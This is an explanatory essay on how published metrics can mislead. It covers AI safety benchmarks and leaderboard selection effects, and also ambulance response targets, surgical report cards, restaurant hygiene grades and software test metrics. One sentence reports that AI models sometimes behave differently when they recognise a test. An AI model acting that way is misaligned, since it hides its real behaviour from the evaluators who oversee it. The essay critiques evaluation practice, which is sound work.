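A safety benchmark can be unrelated to capability and still be a poor guide to danger. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and compared them with the way engineers assess risk, which is usually by how likely a failure is and how bad it would be. They found that 79% of the benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on the share of answers that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished more severe harms from less severe ones, and only 14 of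 those gave a principled reason for their scale.

Coverage was also narrow. The reviewers classed 170 benchmarks as testing for well-understood risks with predetermined triggers, and only two as looking for entirely unforeseen behaviour. About two-thirds tested a single exchange, though people often talk to a model at length or let it act on their behalf. (The reviewers sorted the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative.)

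Pass rates also ignore how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

They applied it to Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, using a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm, and such requests made up 0.05% of real ones, so about one real request in 90,000 would be a self-harm request that the model didn't refuse (0.022 × 0.0005). It refused 95.1% of hateful or toxic test requests, but these were more common in real conversations, so about one request in 15,000 would get through. The published table seems to mix up violence and sexual content, which had refusal rates of 81% and 85%. On either reading, one of the two would get through in about one request in 100, roughly a thousand times as often as self-harm.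 It would be hard to see a difference that large from the refusal rates alone.

This correction works only if a model refuses real requests as often as test requests of the same kind, which may not be true. It also leaves out severity, even though one answer that helps someone hurt themselves may matter more than a thousand insults.

Estimating actual harm from a benchmark failure rate requires several other numbers. Yu and colleagues, for example, estimated what a medium-sized platform might expect to pay each year because GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, reproduced copyrighted text. They multiplied a 0.6% failure rate by the share of requests that try to trick the model (1%), the chance that an infringement leads to a legal claim (0.2%), 3.6 million requests a year and average damages of $31,591, which gives about $14,000. The estimate is probably too high, because the 1% covers every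 kind of trick, not only attempts to extract copyrighted text.

One of those numbers is how many people use the model. Yu and colleagues also built a trial benchmark of how models respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both fell short in 12.5% of cases, but the estimated potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, largely because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. These figures estimate exposure and don't count injured teenagers. An AI model graded the responses, and its grades exactly matched an expert's on 77% of a sample of 30 items.

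Comparing scores from different benchmarks is harder still. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks and found that measurements with the same name often measure different things. A "safety score" can mean that a model never leaked forbidden information, that it suited its answers to a particular user, or that it followed medical ethics. Some benchmarks reward a model for refusing harmful requests and others for not refusing harmless ones, so a model that refused everything would get full marks on the first kind and none on the second. Solanke describes one benchmark, NESSiE, that avoids this by giving credit only when a model both withholds what it should and provides what it should.

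### Publishing the best of many results

Even a good safety test can produce a misleading score if a developer runs it many times and publishes the best result. The best-documented case of this problem is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by what people like rather than by safety. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The leaderboard turns these votes into ratings, and on the usual scale a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its contests. Ren and colleagues still included it among the benchmarks for "alignment", with a correlation of 0.62 with capability.

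*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model and could then publish only the best. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 counting the image leaderboard. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they had a stake in the findings.

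Selection raises a published score even if every version is equally good. Suppose the measured scores of ten versions follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If F(x) is the chance that one score falls below x, the chance that all ten do is F(x)¹⁰. This equals one half when F(x) is about 0.933, which happens 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best of ten will therefore typically be about 1.5 standard deviations better than average. (Its exact average is 1.54.)

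How many points this adds depends on how much the scores vary:

| Versions tested | Expected lead of the best, in standard deviations | Gain if the standard deviation is 5 points | 27 points | 65 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 15 | 37 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 42 | 100 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9 | 50 | 121 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 61 | 146 |

Singh and colleagues' best-known figure is a simulated gain of about 100 points from picking the best of ten versions, which implies a standard deviation of about 65 points. In the same paper, they also report a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions, which implies a standard deviation of about 27. The two figures can't come from the same assumptions, because the best of 20 should score higher than the best of ten.

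The leaderboard's operators, now called Arena, replied that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived. They also said that their policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit several versions if there was capacity.

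The two estimates differ so much partly because they describe different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note arguing against the simulation, separates luck from real differences between versions. The operators' 11 points come from simulating identical models, so they reflect only luck. According to the note, picking the best version is not a distortion if the versions really differ, because a benchmark is meant to help people find the best model.

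That answer makes the 100-point figure look much too high as an estimate of pure luck, but it is less convincing about rankings. A developer that tries 27 versions and keeps the one voters like best can overtake a rival that entered only one, even if the rival's models are better on average. New votes won't undo that advantage, because voters really do prefer the chosen version. They may prefer it for its friendly tone, which doesn't show whether it is reliable.

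Singh and colleagues ran two small experiments on the real leaderboard. In the first, they entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The error ranges overlapped, as the operators pointed out, so the difference is about what chance would produce. In the second, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Those error ranges also overlapped, and one pair isn't enough to show how much versions usually differ.

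Developers can also train models to do well on a particular test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It gained little on other tasks. Arena objected that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge and only 500 questions, so the result may not carry over to the leaderboard. The result still suggests that access to a test's questions can raise a model's score without making it much better in general.

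Under a change in LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025, a developer that tests more than ten versions at once gets a "provisional" score until its released model has collected 2,000 new votes. This corrects fairly well for scores inflated by luck. But developers can still keep the results of unreleased versions private, whereas Singh and colleagues wanted the leaderboard to publish every result and limit the number of versions.

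Safety test results in a system card usually aren't checked against new data after publication. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 5% of dangerous requests, and its developer tests it on 400 of them. The developer should expect 20 failures, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. If it repeats the test ten times with new requests and publishes the best run, it will typically report 13 failures, or 3.3%. That figure would be accurate for that run, but the model would still give harmful answers to 5% of dangerous requests. A reader therefore needs to know how many times the developer ran the test.

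### Which results developers choose to report

Developers also choose which tests to mention. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of these, 63% appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 39% in the announcement of only one model. Even the most popular, a mathematics competition, appeared in less than half of the announcements.

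This makes models hard to compare and lets a developer easily leave out a test on which its model did badly. It doesn't prove that developers do so, because a company may have an innocent reason to pick different tests, such as a model meant for a different job.

The 15 most popular benchmarks have little to do with danger, and none of them tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests. One of them, GPQA Diamond, consists of very hard science questions written to help researchers study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues therefore included GPQA among the safety benchmarks, and found that its scores had a correlation of 0.78 with capability. Developers now highlight it mostly to show how much their models know.

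Criticism of a benchmark doesn't seem to stop developers from citing it either. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of the test's mentions in announcements that year came after the report.

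Baack and colleagues studied announcements and left out system cards, where developers put most of their safety results. Their findings are therefore better evidence about how companies advertise their models than about whether they hide safety problems.

### Results with and without safeguards

A safety result can also mislead if a developer doesn't say whether it tested the model before or after adding safeguards. Developers usually add these before release, for example by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should publish test results from both stages.

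Test results without safeguards indicate what a model could help someone do if the safeguards failed, for instance because a user found a way round them or stole the model. Results with safeguards indicate what an ordinary user can get from it. If a developer publishes only results with safeguards, readers cannot tell whether the model would be dangerous without them.

Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' dangerous knowledge by asking chemistry questions mild enough for the models to answer. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

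| Model | Correct answers to the chemistry questions | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 knew about the same amount, but GPT-4o was much more willing to share it. Both o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused most of the requests, but o1 would have been more worrying if its safeguards had failed. Each column on its own would have shown only one of these differences.

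The questions are only a rough stand-in for the ability to make a weapon, and Bowen and colleagues say that this was a demonstration, not a formal safety assessment. They also found that companies' reporting varied a lot at the time. OpenAI had published results both with and without safeguards for o1, Anthropic only results without them for Claude 3.5, and Google only results with them for Gemini 1.5.

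A company might reasonably worry that publishing detailed results from tests of models without safeguards would show attackers which model is most worth breaking into. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the company could at least state whether the model crossed a danger threshold set in advance, and let government institutes test the unprotected version under strict security.

### Whether the tested model is the one people use

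In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena, which puzzled users who didn't find it that good. According to a press report, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the reason may have been that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", from the one it released to the public. If so, the votes were for that version, and the ranking didn't measure the public one.

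Less obvious mismatches may be common. Users interact with a model plus hidden instructions, content filters and software that decides which version answers, and the company can change any of these without announcing it. Other companies may host the same model with different settings. A safety test of the original model may therefore no longer apply to what people are using.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026) reports an audit of public documentation from seven developers and six hosting companies. To connect a published safety test to a running service, an outsider would need to know exactly which version the developer tested, which version is running now, and which changes lead the company to test again or narrow its earlier claims. None of the 13 companies documented all of this consistently.

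The auditors also ran four small experiments on live services. They found that the model DeepSeek V3 behaved differently depending on which service hosted it, and that a single service could behave differently in different languages. They also sent repeated test requests over 30 days and found changes. They could not tell what caused these differences, because no public information linked the running systems to a particular tested version.

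The audit doesn't show that any company secretly made its model less safe. Some of the changes may well have been improvements, and companies may keep better records internally than they publish. But an outsider can't tell from a safety score which version of the model was tested.

### Forecasting behaviour in real use

Developers can narrow the gap between tests and use by testing a model on the kinds of conversation its users have. OpenAI's 2026 deployment simulation was meant to do this, and it forecast how often a model would misbehave in real use. A developer can compare such a forecast with what happens after release, which it can't do with most safety scores.

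Most safety tests instead use hard prompts, which researchers pick because they are likely to make a model fail. These tests are good for finding weaknesses but can be a poor guide to how often a model fails in actual use. Suppose users have a million conversations with a model, of which 1,000 are as hard as the researchers' prompts. The model fails in 20% of the hard conversations and 0.01% of the rest, which makes about 300 failures. A new version fails in only 10% of the hard conversations but 0.05% of the rest. Total failures double to about 600, even though the failure rate on hard prompts has halved.

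Models also sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, which is another reason to make tests resemble ordinary use.

A realistic sample has the opposite weakness, because it will rarely contain the worst cases. If a model does something catastrophic once in a million conversations, a simulation of 10,000 has a 99% chance of missing it. The developer would need to simulate about three million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Researchers still have to use hard prompts to search for dangers that rare.

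## Whether publication improves outcomes or only records

When a published number improves, people may be doing better work or only recording it more favourably. British ambulance services, American heart surgeons and Californian restaurants are useful test cases because researchers could compare them with counterparts in places that published less or used publication differently.

### One ambulance target in four countries

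During the late 1990s and early 2000s, the four countries of the United Kingdom set their ambulance services the same target of reaching 75% of "category A" calls, the emergencies that may be immediately life-threatening, within 8 minutes. Only England made the target part of its public star ratings, which covered ambulance services from 2002 to 2005. An English service that reached fewer than 65% of these calls in time got no stars.

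Bevan and Hamblin's *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* reports that three of England's 32 services met the target in 2000–01, and the worst service, London, reached only 42% of category A calls in time. By 2004–05, 26 of 31 services met it and the worst reached 68% of these calls in time. Wales and Scotland still reached less than 60% in time, and Northern Ireland reached 51% in 2005–06.

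Wales is the fairest comparison, because it shared England's 2001 deadline, while Northern Ireland had until 2005 and Scotland until 2007–08. The Welsh government responded to failure by lowering the target to 65% and then to 60%, and the service missed both. Welsh auditors found that the service spent more per head than rural English services and that England's definitions would have given Wales only 0.6% more category A calls, so neither money nor definitions explain the gap. But Wales had a single ambulance service with old vehicles, inflexible shifts and weak management, and it might have done badly under any system.

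The pattern within England is more convincing. The ratings had no 8-minute target for less urgent calls, and only one service reached 75% of those calls within 8 minutes in any year from 2000–01 to 2004–05. The ratings included a slower target for these calls, but it counted for less. The number of services that met it fell from 18 in 2001–02 to 11 in 2003–04, and then to seven in the year when it was left out of the ratings for six months. Services seem to have improved little except what the ratings rewarded. If extra money or better vehicles had caused the improvement, responses to less urgent calls should have become faster too.

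### What a pile-up just under 8 minutes reveals

Ambulance services recorded their own response times, so staff could record late arrivals as on time. Doing so left traces in the data. Traffic doesn't change at exactly 8 minutes, so the number of arrivals should fall smoothly from one minute to the next, with no sudden drop just after the 8-minute target.

Suppose an invented service has 2,000 category A calls in a year, and its staff alter the times of 120 that arrived slightly late:

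| Recorded arrival | Honest records | Altered records |
|---|---|---|
| 6:01–7:00 | 340 | 340 |
| 7:01–8:00 | 300 | 420 |
| 8:01–9:00 | 260 | 140 |
| All calls within 8 minutes | 1,380 (69%) | 1,500 (75%) |

The altered records have too many calls just under 8 minutes and too few just over it, and the service now appears to meet its target.

The Commission for Health Improvement, which inspected the health service, found breaks like this when it reanalysed every English ambulance service's data. About a third of the services had "corrected" times by hand. Where the break was clear, inspectors fitted a trend to the calls with recorded response times between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes and predicted from it how many should fall in the next minute. In most of the services with a significant break, the real number lay outside the prediction's 95% range. This method is better at detecting alterations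 than at counting them, because the altered calls fall in the minute used to fit the trend.

A spike can have causes other than gaming. One service had spikes at every whole minute because its staff rounded the times they entered by hand. In other settings, a spike can reflect real work, such as hospital staff hurrying to treat patients close to a time limit.

### How much of the improvement was real

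The inspectors estimated that the most dramatic alterations to recorded times had raised a service's result by at most 6%, while results had improved by up to 20% since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin therefore conclude that the ratings produced substantial real improvement. Both figures are maximums and may come from different services, so altered times could account for all of the improvement at a service that improved only slightly. But the alterations were too small to explain why England as a whole reached 75% while the other countries stayed below 60%.

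The 6% also doesn't cover every kind of gaming. Each service decided what counted as category A, and the share of emergency calls in that category varied fivefold between them. Staff at many services alleged that control rooms put a call in category A only if they expected to reach it in time. That would leave no sharp break at 8 minutes, because nobody can predict an arrival to the second. The inspectors found hard evidence of misclassification only once. But a 2006 audit prompted by whistleblowers found that six of the 31 services had recorded response times inaccurately, and that some had changed a call's category afterwards to suit the time achieved.

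Exposure did not reliably stop the practice either. The inspectors had identified Wiltshire's service as one of the worst offenders. Up to three years later, its control room staff still changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

The improvement was probably real but smaller than the published figures suggest. Some services made changes that should have got ambulances to patients sooner. Essex, for example, bought new vehicles and improved its staffing. The two researchers had some stake in the findings, since Bevan had helped to develop the star ratings, but they also publicised the gaming. According to LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a page promoting Bevan's research, Scotland later matched England's performance after it strengthened accountability for meeting targets. This is consistent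 with pressure working, though the page gives no figures.

Hospitals can game published metrics even under weaker threats than England's. New Zealand published how many patients left its emergency departments within six hours, and put only informal pressure on managers. Researchers found that hospitals had stopped the clock early or moved patients to short-stay units that existed in name only. *Beyond Targets* (Hamblin and Shuker, 2020) describes this kind of gaming as "gilding the lily" of a genuine initial improvement.

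Response time is a proxy for survival. The English target was based on an estimate that meeting it could save up to 1,800 heart attack patients under 75 each year. A Scottish study of people whose hearts had stopped found that 6% survived to leave hospital, and estimated that 8 to 10% would if ambulances reached them within 8 or 5 minutes. But the ratings didn't record survival, so a crew that arrived after 8 minutes and one second missed the target even if it saved the patient. Bevan and Hamblin suggest also recording how often crews restart a patient's heart. This would have been a good check on the response times, because editing those times in the control room wouldn't change the number of patients revived.

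### Heart surgeons and the patients they turned away

In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. By then, its bypass death rate, adjusted for how ill patients were, was the lowest of any state.

The Scottish authorities also published outcomes for their hospitals, but hospital staff rarely used them. Mannion and Goddard (2001), in *Impact of published clinical outcomes data*, interviewed 48 staff at eight hospital organisations. Six organisations reported some action, but only to check the data. Hospitals mainly used the figures to support requests for money, and one health board refused a hospital extra funding because the hospital's results were already satisfactory. Most nurse managers and junior doctors knew little or nothing about the reports. One clinical director said that "we are not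 really held to account at all" on the indicators.

The interviews focused on stroke and breast cancer. They help explain why people used New York's reports and ignored Scotland's, but they can't show whether Scottish heart patients fared worse as a result.

New York's falling death rate is also hard to interpret, because surgeons can lower their death rates by refusing the patients most likely to die. Suppose 900 moderately ill patients and 100 very ill ones need an operation. Surgery kills 2% of the moderately ill and 12% of the very ill, but 20% of the very ill die without it. If surgeons refuse all the very ill patients, the death rate from surgery falls from 3% to 2%, while total deaths rise from 30 to 38.

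| | Surgeons operate on everyone | Surgeons refuse half of the very ill |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1,000 | 950 |
| Deaths after surgery | 30 | 24 |
| Published death rate | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Deaths among refused patients | 0 | 10 |
| All deaths | 30 | 34 |

When surgeons refuse risky patients, the published death rate can improve even as more people die. Adjusting the rate for how ill patients are doesn't fully prevent this, because the adjustment covers only what hospitals record, and surgeons can see risks in person that the records omit. Even with a perfect adjustment, a surgeon who performs few operations might refuse a risky patient for fear that two or three unlucky deaths would put them at the bottom of the list.

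*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) cites a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said that report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. To include patients whom surgeons might have turned away, the researchers followed elderly Americans who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had an operation. Surgeons could not influence who entered this group by choosing whom to operate on. The researchers then compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania, which had introduced report cards on bypass surgery, with trends in other states.

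The patients who got bypass surgery in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere, judged by how much hospital care they had needed in the year before. Bypass operations became more common among healthier heart attack patients but not among sicker ones, and treatment came later. Among the sicker patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points and repeat heart attacks by about 0.4. The 1994 rates among all heart attack patients were 9.4% and 5.5%. Mortality within a year rose by about 0.45 points from a base of 33%, but this increase was only marginally significant.

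When Dranove and colleagues looked only at patients who had bypass surgery, they too found an apparent success, with the share who died within a year falling by about one percentage point. Researchers could therefore find either benefit or harm in the same records, depending on whether they counted patients who had not had surgery. This also weakens the evidence from New Jersey, where deaths after bypass surgery fell once the state began its own programme, because that study counted only people who had the operation.

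The case against report cards has limits too. Heart attack patients accounted for only about a quarter of elderly people's bypass operations, so the study provides much less evidence about the rest. It also covers at most the first four years of the programmes, and Dranove and colleagues accept that the longer-run benefits could be large. There were already some benefits, because sicker heart attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which are probably better at treating them. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (2026), an overview by Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, also finds modest improvements in some outcomes alongside avoidance of high-risk cases, although it did not formally assess the quality of the studies it covers.

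Some of the harm may come from the choice of what to publish. California and Wisconsin reported deaths among all patients with an illness, not only those who had an operation, so surgeons had less to gain by refusing to operate. Dranove and colleagues found no robust sign of patient selection in those states, and heart failure among heart attack patients fell by 0.6 points relative to other states. But those reports used cruder data and probably put less pressure on anyone.

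### A famous success with restaurant grades

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene letter grades to display where customers could see them. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores had risen, that customers had responded to the grades, and that hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by 20%.

Few results about disclosure have been more influential. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide went on to adopt restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that people cited the fall in illness in 61% of the policy debates it identified. Weil, Graham and Fung, who devised the "action cycle" of disclosure, treated Los Angeles as a model case.

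Ho and colleagues at first believed the result. While designing a randomised trial of grades around Seattle, they found that food poisoning admissions varied so much by chance that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect. They then re-examined the Los Angeles data to find out why a fall had been so easy to detect there. Jin and Leslie had used data from 1995 to 1999, so Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added decades of data on reported illnesses.

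The longer record included one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, which struck the south of the state in the mid-1990s. Investigators traced much of it to a single egg ranch. Producers then introduced stricter testing and vaccinated their hens, and the outbreak was subsiding just as Los Angeles began to post grades. Northern California had seen no comparable rise, so the rest of the state made a poor comparison group.

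Neighbouring Orange County had no restaurant grades, but its rate of reported salmonella fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. Between 1994 and 1999, the rate per 100,000 people fell from 25.2 to 11.8 in Los Angeles and from 24.8 to 11.0 in Orange County.

Ho and colleagues also ran *placebo tests*, in which researchers look for an effect where there can't be one. They applied Jin and Leslie's method to the rest of Southern California as if it had introduced grades in 1998. No county there had changed its policy, but the method still produced "effects" of 24 to 27%, the same as for Los Angeles in the new data.

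The original calculation had a second flaw. Jin and Leslie had compared food poisoning with other digestive disorders, which grades shouldn't affect. With Southern California as the comparison, the approximate percentage changes in admissions after 1998 were:

| | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food poisoning | −19 | −19 | 0 |
| Other digestive disorders | +8 | +9 | −1 |

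The effect of grading is the first difference minus the second, or roughly zero. But the original formula assumed that both kinds of admission followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, so it replaced the −19 and +9 with a single average of −5. Los Angeles then seemed to do about 15 points better than its neighbours on food poisoning and 14 points worse on everything else. Together these looked like a large benefit from grading.

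Correcting only the formula, while keeping the rest of California as the comparison, leaves an apparent fall of roughly 14 to 18%. The effect disappears only with a better comparison group or a broader set of foodborne diseases.

Grades may still have been useful. With Southern California as the comparison, the estimated effect of compulsory grades on illness is zero, but the 95% range runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%, so there could easily have been a worthwhile benefit. Ho and colleagues also didn't re-examine the findings that customers responded to grades and inspection scores rose. Restaurants may well have become cleaner without a detectable effect on illness.

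### When almost everyone gets an A

Rising inspection scores are weak evidence of cleaner kitchens, because inspectors can also become more lenient. San Diego County has graded restaurants since 1947. NBC 7 San Diego, a local television station, analysed nearly 35,000 routine inspections there from 2014 onwards and found that 99.2% resulted in an A. Another 100 resulted in a B and 11 in a C.

Inspectors start from 100 points and subtract some for each violation. A score of 90 is enough for an A. The station found a spike in scores of exactly 90 and very few of 89. The pile-up resembles the one in ambulance times, but here the outside inspectors appear to have produced it. A former inspector recalled that colleagues joked about "mercy 'A's", which they gave to restaurants that deserved a high B but fixed a problem on the spot. In 2016, one diner scored 90 although inspectors had found vermin,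 unsafe food temperatures and staff who didn't wash their hands.

San Diego's scoring rules also make an A easy to get. The county once took off eight points for a major violation but now usually takes off four. A restaurant with two major violations and no others would have scored 84 (a B) under the old rule and now scores 92 (an A). In Santa Clara County, which still takes off eight, only 57.5% of inspections scored 90 or more. The difference between the counties is therefore weak evidence of whose restaurants are cleaner.

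San Diego officials said that so many A's meant "the system is working", because restaurants were meeting the standard. They may be partly right. A B is so rare that it must be embarrassing, and the former inspector said that owners who got one lost customers. That could push restaurants to stay just above the cutoff for an A. But the threat of a B is weaker if owners expect an inspector to spare them one, and customers can't use the grade to choose between restaurants when almost all of them have an A.

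### Changed behaviour without clear gains in health

The evidence that publication changed behaviour is much stronger than the evidence that it made anyone healthier. English ambulance services almost certainly reached more urgent calls in time, but their ratings didn't measure whether more patients survived. Report cards seem to have changed which patients surgeons accepted, and in the short run this probably harmed some of the sickest. In Los Angeles, the claimed fall in illness disappeared when researchers used better data.

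The ambulance case also shows that evidence of gaming doesn't disprove a real improvement. A service can buy vehicles and reorganise its shifts, and still alter the recorded times of calls it reached late. Only a measure that the service doesn't control can show how much of the reported improvement is real.

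## What happens when software teams are measured

Software companies can measure their programmers in great detail, because the computers they work on already record nearly everything they do. Most of these numbers stay inside the company, but open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, publish many of theirs. Three measures have been common for decades:

- *Test coverage*: the share of a program's code that runs during its automated tests.
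- *Lines of code*: how much code a programmer or team writes.
- *Story points*: a team's own estimates of the effort each task needs, added up over the tasks it finishes.

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme run by Google, popularised four measures of how well a team delivers its work:

- *Deployment frequency*: how often the team puts changes into use.
- *Lead time*: how long a change takes to get from the programmer to the users.
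- *Change failure rate*: the share of changes that cause a failure needing a quick fix.
- *Recovery time*: how long the team takes to restore service after such a failure.

Lines of code and story points are easy to inflate. A programmer can write long-winded code, and a team can look two-thirds more productive by relabelling its three-point tasks as five-point tasks. The DORA measures are harder to game because they cover both speed and reliability, so a team that rushes its changes should see more of them fail.

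A team can still lower its failure rate while users see as many failures as before. Suppose it makes ten large changes a month and two fail, a failure rate of 20%. If it splits each change into five parts and deploys them separately, two failures in 50 deployments give a rate of 4%. However, small changes are easier to check and undo, so a team that splits its work just to improve its numbers may become more reliable anyway.

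### Tests that check nothing

A test can run code without checking whether the code works. Here an invented shop's program should subtract a discount from a price but adds it instead:

```
def final_price(price, discount):
    return price + discount

def test_final_price():
    final_price(100, 20)
```

The test runs the whole function, so coverage is 100%. It passes because it never checks the answer. If the programmer added a check that the answer is 80, the test would fail, since the function returns 120. Even a test with a check can miss the fault if it uses a discount of zero, because the function then returns the right answer, 100.

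*Mutation testing* is a stricter way to judge tests. A tool puts small faults into a working program, such as changing a minus sign to a plus, and reruns the tests after each one. The *mutation score* is the percentage of these faults that make at least one test fail, leaving out changes that don't affect what the program does. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that some sets of tests had 100% coverage but a mutation score of only 4%.

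Such extreme cases don't show whether coverage is usually a bad guide. In the best-known study of that question, Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes measured 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs in 2014. Larger sets of tests tend to run more code and catch more faults, so coverage and fault detection could rise together even if coverage itself meant little. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore compared sets of the same size. *Silent Success* (2026) describes the remaining correlation as low to moderate, and Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that nobody should use coverage as a quality target.

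Later results are mixed. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) describes two studies by Kochhar and colleagues. In the first, which used the real history of two large systems, coverage correlated moderately with test effectiveness in one system and strongly in the other. In the second, of 100 open-source Java projects, coverage had no significant correlation with the number of bugs found after release. *On the Relation Between Unit Testing and Code Quality* (2019) examined 680 data points and found that coverage accounted for only about 3% of the variation in defects.

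In the studies of bugs after release, a program's popularity could hide a real benefit from test coverage. People report more bugs in popular programs, which may also have better tests.

AI models now write many tests, so researchers have repeated the 2014 study on AI-written tests. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found a weak to moderate correlation between coverage and the detection of real bugs when it pooled all the tests, and a moderate to strong one when it compared models by their averages. Presumably a more capable model writes tests that both run more code and check it better. Coverage may therefore help a company choose between models without showing whether a particular set of tests is good.

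None of these studies examined what happens when a manager demands 90% coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes drew their test sets at random from tests that developers had already written, presumably mostly to find faults. A programmer who has to reach 90% has a reason to write empty tests like the one above, which would make coverage a worse guide than the studies suggest.

### What happened when GitHub removed a number

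GitHub, the largest site for sharing open-source code, used to show the lengths of each developer's longest and current *streaks* on their public profile. A streak was a run of consecutive days on which the developer had contributed. GitHub removed both figures without warning on 19 May 2016.

This was an unusually good natural experiment because a number disappeared suddenly and little else changed. Researchers normally study the effects of starting to publish a number, often as part of a wider reform. Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020), in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, reconstructed the daily activity of 433,138 developers to see what followed the removal.

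| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of streaks longer than 14 days | 26 days | 22 days |
| Streaks of at least 14 days that passed 100 days | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Days with just one contribution, in streaks of at least 60 days | 36% | 32% |
| Share of contributions made at weekends, all developers | 21.9% | 21.8% |
| Share of contributions made at weekends, developers with a streak of at least 20 days | 24.3% | 24.0% |

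The decline in streak lengths was measured between early 2016 and early 2017, so other trends could have contributed to it. But one of the largest drops in the share of developers on a streak came right after the counters were removed, which a slow trend wouldn't explain.

The days with a single contribution are the best sign that people had been contributing to keep the counter going. Such days were most common near the end of long streaks, where their share fell from more than 40% before the change to about 36% after it. Moldon and colleagues doubt that these contributions were worth much, though they didn't measure quality.

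The effect on weekend work was tiny over a full year. In the weeks around the removal, the estimated fall ranged from 2.4 to 9.9 percentage points, depending on how many weeks the researchers included. Estimates that vary this much deserve little weight, especially since an American holiday weekend came soon after the removal.

The researchers also followed more than 1,600 developers who had joined public challenges to write code for 100 days in a row. Many gave up their streaks within days of the counter's removal. Others carried on without it, and many of them stopped almost as soon as they reached 100 days, so for some developers the goal itself was enough to keep them going.

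Publishing the streaks therefore changed behaviour even though GitHub offered no prize for them. Developers may have been motivated partly by their careers, since employers look at these profiles, and partly by competition with friends. The evidence for competition is less consistent than Moldon and colleagues suggest. Developers with streaks of at least 15 days were less clustered among one another's contacts a year later, but clustering hardly changed for streaks of at least eight days.

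### Badges and security scores

Many open-source projects display *badges*, small images on the project's page that show things like whether its tests pass. In *Adding Sparkle to Social Coding*, Trockman, Zhou and colleagues (2018) studied whether badges reflect quality. They surveyed developers and analysed 294,941 code repositories from npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages.

Badges backed by an automatic check were mostly reliable. Projects that displayed the status of their latest build, their test coverage, or whether the outside packages they relied on were up to date tended to have more tests, better contributions from other developers and more current packages. A badge that only states a fact about the project, which its owner can add in a minute, is much weaker evidence for a user. The good practices associated with a badge did not always last.

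Careful owners may be more likely to display badges, so the study doesn't show that the badges made anyone more careful. Either way, a badge can help a user choose between two packages, partly because displaying it is optional. If npm required every package to display its coverage, users could no longer tell from the badge which owners cared enough to measure it.

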